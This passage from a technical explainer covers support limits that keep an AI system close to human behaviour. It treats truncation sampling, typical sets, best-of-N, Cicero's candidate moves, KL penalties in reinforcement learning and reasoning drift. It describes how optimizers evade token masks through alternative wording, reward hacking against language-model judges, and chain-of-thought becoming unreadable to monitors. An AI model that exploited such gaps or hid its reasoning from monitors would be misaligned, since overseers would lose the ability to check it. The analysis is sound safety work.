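| Source of the text | Perplexity | Bits per token | Passages ending in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.38 | 3.6 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.6 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.6 | 28.94% |
| Full sampling | 22.73 | 4.5 | 0.22% |

At these averages, 200 tokens of beam-search text are about 10¹⁸⁴ times as probable as 200 tokens of human text. Much of the beam-search text was a single phrase repeated, and the model gave the phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. The model's predictions lean towards repetition even without search. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that 62 per cent of a model's predicted next tokens had appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49 per cent in human text.

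Newer models fall into loops less often. But Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the gap comes from language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious, so larger models trained the same way would be unlikely to close it. Dull or empty text can also be highly probable. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier translation experiment in which the most probable translation was usually the empty string. A limit that only sets a minimum probability would let the shop's system answer every complaint with an empty message or with one apology repeated sixty times.

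### Truncating the list of next tokens

Developers already remove improbable tokens to improve text quality. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent passages, which Holtzman and colleagues attribute to an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together come up too often. Truncation sets the tail's probability to zero and scales up the rest. The designer of a support limit can use the remaining tokens as an estimate of what a person might write next and ignore their rescaled probabilities.

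Truncation rules differ in where they cut. Suppose that after "My name" people use only three words, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.01. After "The", they use any of 2,000 words, each with a probability of 0.00049. In both cases the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the rest of a 50,000-token vocabulary. With these invented numbers, the rules permit:

| Rule | Tokens it permits | After "My name" | After "The" |
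| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k, k = 40 | The 40 most probable | 3 human words and 37 others | 40 human words |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | The smallest set of most probable tokens with a total probability of at least 0.95 | 1 human word | 1,939 human words |
| Min-p at 0.05 | Tokens at least 0.05 times as probable as the most probable one | 1 human word | 2,000 human words |
| Fixed threshold, ε = 0.0009 | Tokens more probable than ε | 3 human words | None |
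| η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | Tokens more probable than ε or √ε·e⁻ʰ, whichever is lower | 3 human words | 2,000 human words |

In the last row, h is the entropy of the model's prediction, calculated with natural logarithms. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible.

Top-k permits the same number of tokens everywhere, so it is too loose after "My name" and too strict after "The". Top-p drops two human words after "My name" because one word has 95 per cent of the probability. Min-p drops the same two words at 0.05, but at 0.01 it would permit exactly the human words in both contexts. The fixed threshold is the threshold support applied to individual tokens. It fails after "The" because the probability is spread over many human words, which can each fall below the threshold. A density threshold suited to a bend in the road fails in an empty car park for the same reason.

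The 37 stray tokens that top-k permits hardly matter for a sampler, because it picks one of them less than once in 100,000 draws. But a system under a support limit may use one whenever doing so raises the proxy score.

### A language model as human text plus smoothing

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, developed η-sampling from a simple model of what goes wrong in the tail. They treat a language model's prediction as a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution Q:

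$$\hat\beta(x|s)=\lambda_s\,\beta(x|s)+(1-\lambda_s)\,Q(x|s)$$

Q is nearly uniform over the vocabulary and represents the model's hedge against unexpected words. The weight λ is close to 1.

If people never use a token in some context, all of its estimated probability comes from Q. That probability is at most (1 − λ)(1 + δ)/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary and δ is how far Q may depart from uniform. With λ at 0.8, δ at 0.1 and V at 50,000, the bound is 4.4 in a million. People must sometimes use any token whose estimated probability in that context is above the bound. Truncation is then an attempt to undo the smoothing and recover part of the true support.

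The lower threshold for open contexts, such as the word after "The", depends on a further assumption that smoothing has less weight when entropy is high, which Hewitt and colleagues say is probably their most tenuous. For a safety limit, the assumption that Q is near-uniform is a bigger worry. A model's mistakes are often fluent, and it may give a probability of 0.01 to a drug name that no pharmacist would write in that sentence. This cannot happen under the mixture model, because a near-uniform Q gives very little probability to any one token. If the name were the second most probable token, every threshold in the table would allow it, except top-p and min-p in contexts where one word dominates.

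In one example, top-p permitted only "Trump" after "Donald". In tests with GPT-2 Large, readers saw the opening of a document and two possible endings, and chose the ending that more plausibly came from the same document. They preferred the η-sampling ending 53 per cent of the time and the top-p ending 40 per cent. The researchers also gave the model openings that ended in a repeated phrase. With top-p, 47 per cent of continuations kept repeating, compared with 26 per cent for η-sampling and 23 per cent for a fixed threshold.

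These tests measure how good the text is, not whether people would ever have used the excluded tokens. Hewitt and colleagues say it is very difficult to work out which kinds of sequences truncation disallows, and warn that truncation may stop a model from discussing topics or names that are already rare.

### When a threshold guarantees human tokens

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a high enough threshold admits only tokens with nonzero true probability. The proof assumes that the model never underestimates any token's log probability by more than δ, so each token's estimated probability is at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. It doesn't need a near-uniform Q.

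If people never use a certain token, the true probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1, so their estimated probabilities add up to at least e^(−δ). The unused token's estimated probability is therefore at most 1 − e^(−δ), and any threshold at or above this number excludes it.

The required threshold rises quickly with the size of the errors:

| Largest ratio of true to estimated probability | Threshold required | Most tokens that can pass |
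| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the model gives even one rare word half its true probability, the proof doesn't support any threshold below 0.5, and at most one token can pass a threshold that high. Models are also most likely to make large relative errors on rare words. The theorem therefore helps explain why truncation works, but it can't justify the thresholds of around 0.001 that people use in practice.

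The threshold also discards every human token whose estimated probability falls below it. A threshold of 0.091 removes two of the three human words after "My name" and all 2,000 after "The". Finlayson and colleagues use internet text to represent the true distribution, so a designer who wanted the same guarantee for pharmacists would need an imitator that met the error condition on pharmacists' writing.

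A threshold cannot discard a bad token and keep a good one that the model ranks lower. Finlayson and colleagues found a way to do this for errors caused by the softmax bottleneck. A language model computes its scores from an internal vector much shorter than the vocabulary, perhaps 1,000 numbers for 50,000 tokens, so it can produce only some of the possible distributions. When the true distribution is not among them, the model learns the closest one it can produce, which distorts some tokens' probabilities in predictable ways.

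Their method, basis-aware threshold sampling, checks each token by looking for a distribution that gives it zero probability but would still have led the model to the same output. If no such distribution exists within the permitted error, people must sometimes use the token. In their three-token example, the model's probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and no true probability is more than 1.9 times its estimate. The method accepts the second and third tokens and rejects the first. The corresponding threshold of 0.47 would accept only the second.

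The guarantee holds only if the model has found the best output it can produce in every context, which real training doesn't ensure. In pilot tests on GPT-2 models of four sizes, no method was consistently best, and human raters preferred the new method only narrowly. That method can check a single token in about a second, but checking the whole vocabulary is too slow. A designer could use it to check the tokens a system chooses but not to list all the permitted ones.

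### Errors add up over a reply

Even a small error rate per token makes an error likely somewhere in a long text. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one that no person would write there, a reply of n tokens has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of containing at least one such token. That is 18 per cent for 200 tokens and 63 per cent for 1,000. To keep the chance below 1 per cent for 1,000 tokens, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

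One error tends to cause others, but this calculation assumes that errors are independent. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts from a body of text. They smoothed the model by giving every word some probability. Once it generated a word that had never followed the previous four, it had no counts for the new context, and the rest of the passage was a string of unrelated words. Neural networks perform better in unfamiliar contexts, but their estimates of β are also less reliable there, so a token limit is least effective just after it has let an error through.

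Since a token limit also misses strange replies made of plausible tokens, the designer has to test whole sequences as well.

### Typical sets

When someone flips a coin 100 times and it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence is 100 heads. Nobody expects to see it, because its probability is about 7 × 10⁻²³. Each sequence with about 60 heads is even less probable, but there are so many of them that together they account for most of the probability. Meister and colleagues use this example to introduce the typical set, which contains the sequences whose average surprise is close to what the process produces in the long run:

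$$\left|-\frac{1}{T}\log_2\hat\beta(y|s)-H\right|<w$$

T is the length of sequence y, H is the long-run average in bits per token, and w is the permitted deviation. For the coin, H is 0.97 bits per flip, while a sequence of 100 heads averages only 0.74 bits per flip.

For a stationary process (one whose rules don't change over time) that keeps revisiting all its possibilities, the typical set contains nearly all the probability once T is large enough, and has about 2^(TH) members. If T is 200 tokens and H is 2 bits per token, the set permits about 10¹²⁰ replies, each with a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰. Because the set has an upper limit on probability as well as a lower one, it also excludes repetitive loops, which are too probable.

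The designer should set the range using human text, because text sampled from a language model nearly always falls in that model's own typical set, even when it is incoherent. For GPT-2 Large, a range of 3 to 4.2 bits per token would include the human average of 3.6 and exclude the averages for greedy decoding, beam search and full sampling. Individual human texts vary more than this, so each kind of text needs its own range. For example, a legal notice made of stock phrases might fall below 3 bits per token, and a poem might exceed 4.2.

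An average over tokens can hide a few very strange ones, as SPOT's limit on average density can. A 200-token reply averages 2 bits per token even if 190 tokens carry 1 bit each and the other ten carry 21 bits each.

Meister and colleagues' own method, locally typical sampling, applies the test to every token. It favors tokens whose surprise is close to the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. They found that the difference between the two clusters around zero in human text, which fits research suggesting that speakers avoid words that carry very much or very little information. In their story-writing test, however, human raters scored all the sampling methods almost the same, with averages between 4.09 and 4.15.

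When many words are plausible, using this rule as a support limit can exclude the most probable word for being too predictable, and so forbid what people most often write. A designer could keep the restriction on surprising tokens and use the average over the whole reply to catch text that is too predictable.

### Matching against human text

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A designer with a large collection of human text could permit a reply only if every n-gram in it appears in the collection. This test doesn't use a language model's probabilities, so errors in them can't affect it.

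With a small n, the test lets through text that makes sense only locally. Every five-word run that an unsmoothed 5-gram model produces appears in its source text. Hewitt and colleagues print a sample from such a model that moves from the sensors on a quadcopter to everyone involved having "lived to sing another day".

When n is large, the test rejects ordinary writing. At 2 bits a token, a particular run of 20 tokens would occur about once in a trillion tokens of text, and a run of 25 about once in a quadrillion. The practical limit on n is lower still, because the start of a run is harder to predict without the words before it. Most long n-grams in a fresh human message are therefore new, and a reply with no new ones was probably copied.

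A more useful measure is the share of a reply's n-grams that are new at each length, compared with the share in recent human messages of the same kind. Suppose 30 per cent of the six-token runs in clerks' new messages are missing from the shop's archive. A reply in which 80 per cent are missing deserves a closer look, and so does one in which none are. But shared wording is a poor guide to meaning. "Do take two tablets" and "do not take two tablets" have opposite meanings but share most of their words, while two polite refusals may share none. The archive must also contain only human writing, since a match with an earlier AI system's reply doesn't show that a clerk would write it.

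### What zero sightings can prove

People may sometimes take an action that never appears in the records. If an action has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent records is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a designer who finds no examples can be 95 per cent confident only that the probability is below about 3/n.

For the shop's 500 records of the kettle case, this upper bound is 0.006, which is low enough to place an unseen action below a threshold of 0.01 but not 0.001. The lower threshold would require about 3,000 records. To show that a truncation rule makes fewer than one error in 100,000 tokens, a designer would need human reviewers to check about 300,000 tokens without finding an error.

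The records must also come from the situation in question and be independent of one another. A trillion tokens from the web may include only a few dozen conversations in which a pharmacist answers a question about a particular pair of drugs. If the 500 kettle records come from five clerks with fixed habits, they provide little evidence about what a sixth clerk would do.

Unseen actions can each be rare but common as a group. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, puts their total probability at roughly the share of records that contain something seen exactly once. If a shop has 10,000 messages and 9,900 of them are unique word for word, the chance that a clerk's next message will be new is about 99 per cent. If the designer sorts the same messages by meaning into a few hundred groups, and only 50 groups contain exactly one message, the chance that the next message belongs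 to an unseen group is about 0.5 per cent. A missing group is therefore much better evidence than a missing sentence that a clerk would not send such a message, provided the groups separate messages that differ in harm.

### Producing only valid text and covering all of it

Even with unlimited examples, excluding everything people wouldn't write conflicts with permitting everything they might. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a game in which an adversary chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. The adversary reveals the strings one at a time, in any order, and eventually reveals them all. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string it hasn't been shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language. It is never shown examples of strings outside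 the language or told whether its own strings are right.

A designer working from demonstrations faces a similar problem, where the language is everything the demonstrators might write. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed earlier that for most interesting lists of candidates, no algorithm can always identify the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can still learn to produce only valid strings, for any list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

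The algorithm succeeds by being cautious. Suppose clerks either give refunds to anyone or give them only to customers with receipts, and every refund in the records so far involved a receipt. A system that gives refunds only to customers with receipts stays within what clerks do under either policy, so it doesn't have to determine which one they follow. If a refund without a receipt later appears in the records, the system can rule out the receipts-only policy.

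*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the general procedure. At each step, the algorithm builds a chain of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before. It then produces a new string from the narrowest candidate it has considered in the chain, and considers more candidates as examples accumulate. Eventually the true language joins the chain permanently. Every candidate after it is a subset of it, so the algorithm's strings are valid. But the algorithm may keep moving to narrower subsets and leave out more and more of what people write.

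Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for generators that write one token at a time, as language models do. A program can check whether such a generator could output a given string. They show that if the generator's possible outputs eventually were exactly the valid unseen strings, these checks would be enough to identify the true language. Gold and Angluin's results rule out identification for most lists, so no token-by-token generator can achieve this for those lists. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help if its set of outputs must eventually stop changing. An untruncated softmax model avoids the conflict only by permitting every string, including invalid ones.

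Later work measures how much of the language an algorithm can cover. The 2024 algorithm sometimes covers a share that shrinks to zero, according to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), but a newer one always covers at least half of the language when its strings are ranked in a fixed order. Half is the best possible guarantee because strings the adversary reveals first don't count toward the algorithm's share. The designer already knows that those strings are valid, so the guarantee doesn't mean that half of all valid replies are lost. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that if the adversary reveals only part of the language, the guarantee falls to half of that part's share. If records were drawn from only 40 per cent of what clerks might write, the guarantee would be 20 per cent.

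An algorithm with good overall coverage may still miss whole subjects. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) places strings in a space according to their features and measures coverage in every sufficiently large region. For some lists of candidates, an adversary can force the coverage in such regions to zero, so the generator produces almost nothing in some topics or styles. When strings vary along two or more dimensions, the best generator for one possible language may have to do worse on another. The shop might have to choose between good coverage of warranty claims and good coverage of complaints, depending on which hypothesis about its clerks it takes more seriously.

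Tolerating mistakes doesn't always improve coverage. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the algorithm keep making errors forever at a limited rate. They construct a collection of languages for which an algorithm can eventually stop making errors while covering a negligible share of the language. Allowing errors at any rate, however high, doesn't let it guarantee more coverage. Their example requires an uncountable collection of languages, so it may not resemble any that a designer would face.

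All these results concern what happens eventually, so an engineer can't use them to determine when the last invalid reply has occurred. They also classify strings only as valid or invalid, regardless of how rare or harmful they are. Real records are easier to learn from than examples chosen by an adversary. But the lack of negative examples is a problem in practice too, because a log of clerks' messages contains nothing labeled as something they would never write.

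Kalavasis and colleagues prove that an algorithm given examples of both valid and invalid strings can eventually produce only valid strings and cover all of them, for any countable collection of candidate sets. A designer can collect such examples by showing clerks draft replies and asking which ones they would refuse to send. The most informative drafts are near the edge of the estimated set, where the imitator's probabilities are least reliable. The clerks will report what they believe they would do, which may differ from what they write at the end of a long shift.

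## Enforcing the limit on a language model

An engineer who has an imitator and a threshold must still decide where in the system to apply the limit. It can apply to each token, to the choice among complete drafts, to the reward during training, or to a finished reply or command before the system sends or runs it.

| Where the limit acts | What happens | Main cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
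| Each token | The system can pick only tokens the imitator finds likely enough | An imitator pass for every token | Odd or evasive endings to a bad opening |
| Choice among drafts | The imitator writes N drafts and the system picks the highest-scoring one | N drafts per reply | Picking a draft whose score is wrong |
| Training reward | Training subtracts a penalty for tokens the imitator finds unlikely | An imitator pass over all training text | A large enough reward outweighs the penalty |
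| Finished action | A check blocks unlikely actions | Delay and blocked legitimate work | Missed cases, especially after repeated attempts |

Developers can add a mask or a final check to a system that someone else trained. A training penalty shapes what the system learns, but it doesn't enforce the limit after training.

### Masking tokens

At each step, the system and the imitator both process the text so far. A truncation rule selects the permitted tokens based on the imitator's probabilities. Software then sets the system's score for every other token to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero. The two models must share a vocabulary, and if they are about the same size, the computation roughly doubles compared with running the system alone.

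A mask blocks forbidden tokens one at a time, without accounting for how likely a permitted token is to lead to forbidden ones. Suppose a system begins 90 per cent of its replies with "Sure" and 10 per cent with "Unfortunately". The mask permits everything the system would write after "Unfortunately", but only 1 per cent of what it would write after "Sure". If the engineer discarded every draft containing a forbidden token, about 8 per cent of the remaining replies would begin with "Sure". Under a mask, 90 per cent still do, because "Sure" is permitted, and the system then has to finish those replies with words it would hardly ever have chosen. Discarding drafts avoids this distortion but takes about nine drafts per reply.

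A system that optimizes a proxy score may also get around the mask. If clerks never write "five-star" after "We'll pay you £50 for a", the mask blocks that word, but the system may still be able to write "kind review". Training with the mask on reduces the awkward endings, but it also rewards the system for finding such wordings.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, the imitator writes N complete replies, a scoring model rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score.

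If the imitator writes a particular reply with probability p, best-of-N can return that reply only when at least one of the N drafts matches it. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. Best-of-N therefore makes no reply more than N times as likely as it is under the imitator, so it satisfies a ratio cap with q = 1/N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two replies have the same score:

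$$\pi_N(y|s)=F(y)^N-F^{-}(y)^N$$

F(y) is the probability that a single draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower than y. In the earlier example with actions A to D, best-of-100 takes the harmful action C about 9.5 per cent of the time and has an expected true value of about −7.7, close to the −8.2 of a 0.01-quantilizer.

The KL divergence from the imitator also has a limit:

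$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\hat\beta)\ \le\ \ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 100, the formula gives about 3.6 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If the imitator has two equally likely replies, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large N is. With actions A to D and N = 100, the true divergence is about 2.4. For long replies the formula is nearly exact, because the error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely reply. When that probability is one in a million and N is 100, the error is at most 0.02. The formula is therefore reliable for essays but not for a choice among a few tool calls.

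A rare harmful reply can still become almost certain to occur over enough decisions. Best-of-N sampling with N = 100 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million reply to at most one in 10,000. At that maximum rate, the reply would have a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 independent decisions, compared with 1 per cent if the imitator were used alone. To turn best-of-N into a support limit, the engineer has to discard drafts that fall below the threshold before scoring the rest.

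Raising N soon brings little extra benefit. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-N outscores a single fresh draft in at most N/(N + 1) of comparisons. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 raises that ceiling from 99.0 to 99.9 per cent but loosens the cap on harmful replies tenfold. Choosing among short blocks of text instead of whole replies gives a similar balance of reward and KL with about a tenth as many drafts. But the cap then applies to each block separately, so with ten drafts for each of 20 blocks, a whole reply can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely.

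### When more drafts make the result worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy when the proxy score contains errors. Leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most:

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/e)}{N}+e\sqrt{N}$$

R_max is the highest possible reward, and e is the root-mean-square error of the proxy score over the imitator's replies. C is how many times as likely the comparison policy's replies are, on average, under that policy as under the imitator. As N grows, the left-hand term falls because a good draft is more likely to turn up, but the right-hand term rises because a draft with a badly wrong score is also more likely.

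With R_max at 1, C at 10 and e at 0.01, the two terms are equal at about 280 drafts, where each is 0.17. At 10,000 drafts the right-hand term alone is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. An e of 0.01 could mean that the scorer gives full marks to one worthless reply in 10,000 and rates everything else correctly. If no other reply scores as high, best-of-100 returns the worthless reply 1 per cent of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63 per cent.

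Huang and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one reward model, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. The right N may differ from one prompt to the next, and it depends on an error that the designer usually can't measure.

The alternative method accepts a draft with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A setting, b, determines how strongly it favours high scores. No reply becomes more than about R_max/b + 1 times as likely as before. If R_max is 1 and b is 0.1, the limit is about 11 times, whether the system draws 100 drafts or a million. Extra drafts no longer weaken the guarantee, but the designer still has to choose b.

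### Cicero's list of candidate moves

Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy in 2022, combined a list of human-like candidates with a KL penalty. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, used records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included messages between players. On each turn, Cicero chose its move in four steps:

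1. An imitator read the board and the conversation and predicted what each player would do.
2. Cicero drew 30 candidate moves per player from the imitator and added 30 from a policy trained by playing against copies of itself. It kept the 35 that the imitator found most likely.
3. A planning algorithm called piKL predicted the other players' moves. It assumed that each player wanted a high score but paid a KL penalty for departing from the imitator's prediction.
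4. Cicero took the candidate with the highest value of u(a) + λ log β̂(a), where u is the expected score against those predictions, β̂ is the imitator's probability and λ is 0.003.

The list in step 2 works like a support limit because Cicero could not choose a move outside it. But the list keeps a fixed number of moves instead of applying a threshold, and half of the pool did not come from the imitator. When human play is very predictable, such a list can include moves that people would almost never make.

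Step 4 contains a KL penalty, because a policy that always takes move a has a divergence of −log β̂(a) from the imitator. The penalty is weak. A move 100 times less likely under the imitator than another needs only 0.014 more expected score to be chosen, so the penalty matters mainly when moves have similar value. Cicero therefore came close to picking its own move by expected score alone from a short list. The KL penalty had more effect in step 3, where λ was usually higher, and during self-play training, where it kept the learned policy close to human play.

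Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league and had an average score of 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top tenth among players with more than one game. An earlier agent that trained only against itself had done badly with human players because it learned conventions they didn't share. Meta also found that piKL modelled human play better than imitation alone. But the league results reflect the whole system, so they can't show how much the candidate list contributed. They also measure compatibility with people rather than safety, since Diplomacy players often lie to and betray one another.

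### Checking finished actions

A final check compares a complete reply, tool call or day's work, before it takes effect, with the estimated set of actions a demonstrator would take. If the action falls outside that set, the check can block it, trigger another attempt or pass it to a person. Because the check evaluates the whole action, it can catch a harmful sentence made of ordinary words, which a token mask would miss.

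Cicero's message filters show how imperfect such checks can be. Bakhtin and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from deliberately flawed ones. Together they caught 83 per cent of the nonsense in a test of 362 examples. Another filter caught 65 per cent of messages that contradicted Cicero's planned moves, and removed 24 per cent of all messages. Bland messages such as "ok" rarely contain mistakes, so the classifiers could also have let them through more often than detailed plans. The designers therefore had to choose the combination of classifiers carefully.

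Allowing retries weakens a check. If a system keeps proposing harmful actions and each has an independent 17 per cent chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one of five passes is 61 per cent. After one or two failures, the system should fall back on a safe default or hand the case to a person.

### Penalties during reinforcement learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the usual KL penalty for language models. The reward model scores the complete reply, while the penalty applies to each token:

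$$\lambda\,\big[\log\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the current token, y_{<t} is the text before it, and π_ref is the reference model. If the system gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.005, the penalty is 4.6λ. The reference is often a model fine-tuned on example answers, so it imitates whoever wrote them.

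The reference can also change during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates it periodically, and the experiments in *ARMOR* (2026) reset it to the best model so far. A penalty tied to a moving reference limits how fast the system changes but not how far it moves from human behaviour. If a rare action triples in probability before each update of the reference, it will be 59,049 times as likely after ten updates, even though the system never moved far from its current reference.

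Even a fixed reference may not prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training runs that used a language model as the judge, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. A penalty can also preserve bad behavior in the reference. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that making bad outputs rarer in a fully trained system lowers its penalized reward.

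### Whether current training keeps the penalty

Developers of reasoning models disagree about KL penalties. Much of their training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. The original version includes a KL penalty, but many recent recipes weaken it or leave it out.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model with the penalty in the first stage of reinforcement learning, to stabilize it, and without the penalty in the second, to allow more exploration. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its training objective but lists its coefficient as 0.0, which gives the term no effect, so judging a system's limits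 requires checking the coefficient as well as the formula.

The penalty rules out novel actions because it has no upper limit. *CARE-RFT* (2026) explains that this also deters the system from using tokens that are very unlikely under the reference model, and so from developing new reasoning strategies. Models trained without the penalty improved more on a mathematics benchmark.

Other experiments favour keeping the penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty got worse during training when rewards were sparse, though that penalty was for departing from the policy that had generated the latest data. *SpatialThinker* (2025) found that removing a small penalty hurt spatial reasoning. In *APO*, models trained without the penalty learned reasoning tasks faster but later declined, and they did worse on general benchmarks. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), however, found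 little difference on mathematics, with average accuracy of 53.4 per cent with the penalty and 54.0 per cent without.

These comparisons measure accuracy and stability. They give a developer good reason to drop the penalty for some tasks, but they don't test whether the penalty was preventing actions that no person would take.

### Reasoning text that drifts from human language

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people and automated monitors read it to look for problems. Training that rewards only a correct final answer does not directly reward keeping this text readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, collect several reports of reasoning that was hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese, and a penalty for mixing languages made it more readable but less accurate. METR's evaluation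 of GPT-5 found fragments such as "Ear illusions." In another study, removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning made their performance considerably worse, so the models were probably using those parts.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, both by reinforcement learning and by imitating worked solutions. They showed other models part of each chain of thought, without the question, and asked them to guess the final answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning learned by reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation. Runs that differed only in their random seed also drifted in different directions, so a model from one run may be a poor monitor for a model from another. Qwen showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. The trained models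 had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the models guessing the answers were also small, so the experiment didn't measure how much large models drift or how well people could follow their reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they conclude that reasoning may have to become less readable as models become more capable. Their proof measures drift by the KL divergence with the human distribution as the first argument, so a model that reasoned clearly and always answered correctly would have infinite drift because it never made human mistakes. They reply that human-like reasoning leads to wrong answers on problems people usually get wrong, so a model that answers them correctly must have changed what the words mean. But the model could instead use the reasoning of the few people who succeed. A support limit would allow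 that if such reasoning is common enough to pass the threshold.

The *Ring-Zero* results also suggest that drift isn't inevitable. Tang and colleagues found that simpler training methods produced poorly readable text. Between stages of reinforcement learning, they retrained the original model on the shortest correct solutions, with redundant passages removed. They report that the final model's reasoning was clear and well structured, though they used another language model to rate its clarity.

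Drift can also make the limit less reliable. If an imitator's input includes strange reasoning, the probabilities it assigns to actions may be wrong, because no human text looks like that. It is safer to give the imitator only the original request, the actions so far and the proposed action.

### What to log

The average KL divergence can hide a serious violation. In a 500-token reply, a single token that is 1.2 million times more likely than under the imitator adds only 0.028 nats per token to the average. The log should therefore record the average, the largest ratio in each reply, and the tokens surrounding that ratio for inspection.

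Most training software estimates KL from the tokens the system wrote. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the usual estimators. The k1 estimator is log r, where r is the system's probability for a token divided by the reference's. It is correct on average but can be negative for a single token. The k3 estimator, 1/r + log r − 1, is also correct on average and is never negative, which makes it easier to read in a log, but it is less suitable as a training loss. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), setups with unbiased gradients always outperformed the common practice of putting k3 directly into the loss. If an older version of the system wrote the tokens, k3 also needs a correction, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes.

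Both directions of KL divergence are worth logging. *ARMOR* notes that a system can settle on one shortcut while the usual direction, KL(system‖reference), stays low. The opposite direction, KL(reference‖system), rises when this happens, but estimating it requires text from the reference.

| Quantity to log | What a failing limit looks like |
| --- | --- |
| KL from the original imitator, in both directions | Steady with the system first, rising with the imitator first |
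| KL from the current reference, with the date of its last update | Low after every update while KL from the original imitator keeps growing |
| Largest probability ratio and lowest imitator probability in each action | The extremes worsen while the averages stay flat |
| Share of the system's own probability that the mask removes | Rises during training, because the system increasingly prefers forbidden tokens |
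| Proxy score and audited true value at each N | The score rises with N while true value levels off or falls |
| Rejections and retries at the final check | More actions pass on a second or third attempt |
| How often the system takes each rare action, compared with people | 200 vouchers in 10,000 cases, when clerks would have given about 10 |
| How well a separate model can guess the answer from part of the reasoning | Guesses get worse while the system's accuracy improves |

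The audited true value has to come from people, or from a scorer that was not used in training or selection. Otherwise it may share the proxy score's errors, and the two will rise together even as the replies get worse.

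## Guarding against errors in the estimated set

Masks, penalties and final checks rely on an imitator's predictions, and an optimizer can exploit any mistake in those predictions. If the imitator assigns a probability of 0.001 to an action no clerk would take, the optimizer may take it every time under a loose KL penalty or a threshold below 0.001.

A system can also stay close to the imitator without staying close to the humans, even if the imitator is good. Training raises the imitator's probabilities for whatever people did, which keeps KL(humans‖imitator) small, at about 0.001 in this example. But a system that copies the imitator exactly sometimes commits the act, which the clerks never do, so KL(system‖humans) is infinite. Cohen and colleagues begin with a similar example and then argue that the problem is much worse in unfamiliar situations.

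### Why new situations weaken the limit

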